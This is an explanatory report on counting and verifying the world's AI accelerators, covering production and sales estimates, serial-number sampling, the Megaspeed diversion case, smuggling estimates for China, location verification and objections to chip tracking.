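Wafer figures give only a loose upper limit on how many accelerators a factory has made. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could process about 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. If all of these wafers went to Huawei's Ascend accelerators, SMIC could make tens of millions of processors a year. But *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which explains Epoch AI's method, puts Huawei's 2025 total at only about 800,000 Ascend chips. To narrow the estimate, an inspector would need to know what else the factory had made.

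Packaging allocations should give a tighter estimate, since fewer kinds of chip need packaging of this type. Early in 2025, Morgan Stanley used them to predict that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 accelerators that year. You et al. later estimated 2 million, partly because two data-centre campuses alone seemed to hold 1.3 million. If that is right, the packaging estimate was 30 to 45 percent too low.

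An inspector can also check accelerator counts against memory deliveries, provided they know which accelerator the memory was for. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and its successor, the H200, has 141, so a delivery of 11.28 million gigabytes would be enough for 141,000 H100s or 80,000 H200s.

No public total covers wafers or packaged chips for all makers, so a worldwide balance has to start with sales. Nvidia, the largest seller, reported $102.3 billion of revenue from AI computing products in the year to January 2025, and $111.0 billion in the nine months after that. Analysts divide such figures by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made it possible to test the method for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. He said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million of them outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. You and colleagues calculated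 Hopper revenue of about $126 billion from the company's accounts:

$126 billion / $25,000 ≈ 5.0 million chips

$126 billion / $30,000 = 4.2 million chips

Huang was probably rounding, and some of the revenue may have come from servers or other products. Still, even for the maker that discloses the most, a $5,000 difference in the assumed price changes the count by more than 800,000 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most of the group's 90 percent ranges is about twice the lower end, and its estimates for Amazon are the least certain.

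After buying chips, buyers need time to install them in servers and connect them. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if this takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. So about 4 to 8 million had been sold but were not yet running, and a complete declaration would have to include them.

Epoch AI does not subtract failed or scrapped chips from its total. Losses from age alone have been small so far because the early stock was small. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives 148,000 units of Nvidia's A100 for the first quarter of 2022, with a range of 113,000 to 191,000. These equal 47,000 H100-equivalents, so scrapping all of them would reduce the total by about 0.2 percent. Early failures among newer chips might matter more, but owners rarely report them.

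The table combines these steps, in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 15 percent error on sales and the 5 percent maximum for losses are illustrative assumptions.

| Step | Low | High | How calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 17.0 | 23.0 | 20 million, plus or minus 15% |
| Installed | 10.2 | 18.4 | 12 million less 15%, to 16 million plus 15% |
| Still working | 9.7 | 18.4 | 0 to 5% failed or scrapped |

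The final range is 8.7 million wide, 29 times the size of Colossus 1. Better data would narrow it greatly, but even a 2 percent error on 16 million is 320,000, enough for one cluster of that size. The figures also go out of date quickly, as Epoch AI expected the world's stock to roughly triple again in 2026.

### Counting chips one by one

Makers of AI accelerators can use item accounting, counting chips by serial number instead of estimating how many there are. Epoch AI finds that five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Their shipment lists would cover most of what a declaration should contain.

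Checking a list takes surprisingly little work. Suppose 0.1 percent of the listed chips are missing. By the sampling formula used for plutonium cans, the chance that 3,000 random checks find at least one gap is:

1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95%

The answer is almost the same whether the list has one million chips or 16 million. On the longer list, 0.1 percent is 16,000 chips, which is about a twentieth of Colossus 1 if they are H100s.

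The checks have to be spread across many racks, because Nvidia sells some of its newer chips in racks of 72 and a thief or smuggler would probably take whole racks. Inspectors who checked every chip in 42 racks would look at just over 3,000 chips but in effect make only 42 checks, with about a 4 percent chance of finding a missing rack. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to visit 3,000 separately chosen racks, possibly in dozens of countries.

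They would also need to know that each chip was the one on the list. Someone could copy a serial number onto a cheaper chip, or extract the secret key a chip uses to identify itself electronically. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip Nvidia sells as an accelerator.) Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests, but it has not yet been tested on millions of chips or against an owner who wants to cheat.

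None of this finds a chip that isn't on the list. Chips are small, numerous and easy to resell, and they give off no radiation that would identify them at a border. They produce heat only when running, as any other computer does. Inspectors should therefore get the list from the chip makers and compare it with what a country or company declares.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Investigators have already tried this comparison on a small scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs.

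136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of Colossus 1. Some could have been in transit or in storage when Nvidia looked, so the discrepancy was only a reason to investigate, much like a large quantity of material unaccounted for (MUF) at a nuclear plant. Unlike MUF, it could not be due to measurement error.

More evidence emerged in late 2026. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) adds that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had sent one of the servers containing these chips to Malaysia. AsiaOne's *Malaysia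 probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry began checking with customs whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported chips.

Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. The census will be useful if the lawyers compare their count with suppliers' shipment records. If they only count the GPUs Megaspeed shows them, they can confirm that those GPUs exist but not that Megaspeed has no others.

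At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He did not say how many. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) considers that number the most important thing the hearings were meant to establish. He wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to trace how many chips went to each data centre.

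### Tracing chips already in use

Sales records identify the first buyer, who may be several steps from the current owner. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user. The chip could be diverted at any of these sales.

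Customs records can reveal a diversion if two countries report the same trade differently. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At server prices of $35,000 to $50,000 per GPU, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 64,000 to 91,000 GPUs. But customs data give values and broad categories, not serial numbers. Some of the servers may have contained no accelerators, and the two countries may have classified the same goods differently.

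Other public records can identify the chips' users. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combines Chinese government records with trade and company data to trace how chips enter China, including through university purchases. This method works for chips that arrived years ago, but only if someone recorded the purchase.

Electricity use gives a rough count at large sites. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, and an H100 is rated at 700 watts:

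1.9 billion watts / (2 × 700 watts) ≈ 1.36 million H100s

Epoch AI's estimate is a quarter higher, at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, because OpenAI also had newer chips that do more work per watt. An analyst who didn't know which chips were installed could easily be wrong by that much.

Satellite images can show a new campus, its substations and its cooling equipment, but not what is in the racks. Estimates can differ even for a heavily studied site. You et al. expected Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, to have a million Trainium2 chips online by early January 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that it had around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is only about 750,000 chips at 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100. Satellite images and power data are also little help in finding a few thousand chips in an ordinary office building, or chips stored in a warehouse. Crawford (2026),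 in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. Chips in storage draw no power, and these would be enough for two clusters the size of Colossus 1.

### How a chip can report its location

The most discussed technical check is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so:

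Greatest possible distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds / 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of it. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai could not reply to a server in Singapore in less than 25 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays can also cause it.

CSET's researchers assessed whether five kinds of location check, including video inspections and inventory software, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed signals and physical inspections met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. They still recommend inspections as a supplement, particularly for following up a suspicious result.

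*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the American policy institute IAPS, describes software-only location verification as feasible and fairly cheap. Owners could in principle install the software on chips they already have, though a smuggler presumably would not. The check would not work in a data centre that has no outside connection. An owner who managed to extract a chip's key could also defeat the check by leaving the key on a device in Singapore and sending the chip to Shanghai.

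Inspectors could still learn from chips that did not reply, but only if they had a full list of chips to show which were missing. If 95 percent of a million exported chips replied, inspectors would have 50,000 serial numbers to ask about, some belonging to chips that had failed and some to chips that had been diverted.

### Estimates of smuggling into China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

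Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. First it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from Megaspeed and a case involving employees of the server maker Supermicro. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations. Epoch AI then had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and used a middle value of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent. Before any discount for false allegations, 282,000 known chips would imply a total of about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2.8 million at 10 percent. The estimate therefore depends more on this guess than on the evidence about any individual case.

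The other approach multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. It gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first. Information about sellers is also poor. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that the data were probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers can offer the same ones.

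Two other estimates look similar to Epoch AI's, but the three are not independent. CNAS put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and the CNAS model inspired half of Epoch AI's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate investigations would be.

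National totals depend on which chips are counted. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, but a large part of this is computing that Chinese users rent from data centres abroad. Epoch AI's smuggling figure covers only chips physically moved into China. A treaty would have to specify whether a country declares the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own or the chips they use.

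### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Inspectors can estimate past production of nuclear material from the tails an enrichment plant leaves and from changes in a reactor's graphite. A chip factory leaves no comparable residue, so inspectors counting accelerators would depend on the makers' records. These records are in some ways better evidence, because the wafer manufacturer, memory supplier, packaging plant and designer each keep their own, often in different countries, and a false total would have to be consistent with all of them.

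That protection weakens if one government can influence the whole chain. China is moving in that direction, and outside estimates of its output already differ widely. For 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips, while SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, but uncertainty about what it counted also suggests how little outsiders can verify.

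Serial numbers might partly substitute for physical traces. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians used the serial numbers on captured German tanks to estimate how many Germany had built. If a maker numbered its chips in sequence from 1, and the highest number among 50 chips found at random was 98,000, the same method would suggest that it had made about 100,000. A maker could defeat this method by using random numbers.

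Hidden AI chips also lose their importance sooner than hidden plutonium. Plutonium made in 1960 is still usable in a bomb, whereas You et al. think an AI chip probably lasts three to six years. Newer chips also overtake it quickly. A hidden cluster of 300,000 H100-equivalents would have been 1.5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and its share would fall below 0.2 percent if the stock tripled twice. Past errors would therefore matter less every year as long as factories kept making chips. If a treaty stopped production, the hidden cluster would stay important until its chips wore out, and it would become more important as declared chips failed.

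Access is the biggest practical difference. In most countries the IAEA can at least inspect declared nuclear material. No treaty gives anyone a similar right to inspect AI chips, and private companies own most of them. There is no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity either. One large training cluster, the unit used here, is convenient, but the clusters keep growing, and an owner could link several smaller sites or use chips for purposes other than training.

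*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. It finds no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Chips are easier to verify because they are physical objects, but a perfect count would show how much computing power a country had, not how the country was using it.

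### The case against tracking

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore, for example, might serve an American company or a firm working for a Chinese one. The point about context is sound, and it matters more because companies can rent chips abroad. It is a reason for inspectors to ask for customer records as well as locations. They still need the locations, because an inspector who doesn't know where a chip is can hardly find out who uses it.

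The industry's position on whether the Chip Security Act's requirements are feasible is not entirely clear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

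Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that the chips run. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or any mechanism that would disable a chip outside a permitted area. That answers the fear of deliberate sabotage but doesn't rule out an ordinary programming error in the location software, which is a reason to test the software on a small number of chips first.

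Rehman supports tracking but thinks the bill's inspections are too weak. They would be "periodic", and an owner who knew the date could borrow chips for the day or move undeclared ones out of the building. Random or very short-notice inspections, as in nuclear safeguards, would make both harder, but they would also cost more and disturb customers, and a foreign data centre might refuse them.

Without entering any data centre, inspectors could secure the makers' shipment records before anyone discards them. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His demand applies to one maker and one investigation. For a worldwide count, the other four large designers would also have to preserve their records,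 as would the companies that make their wafers and memory, package their chips and build their servers.
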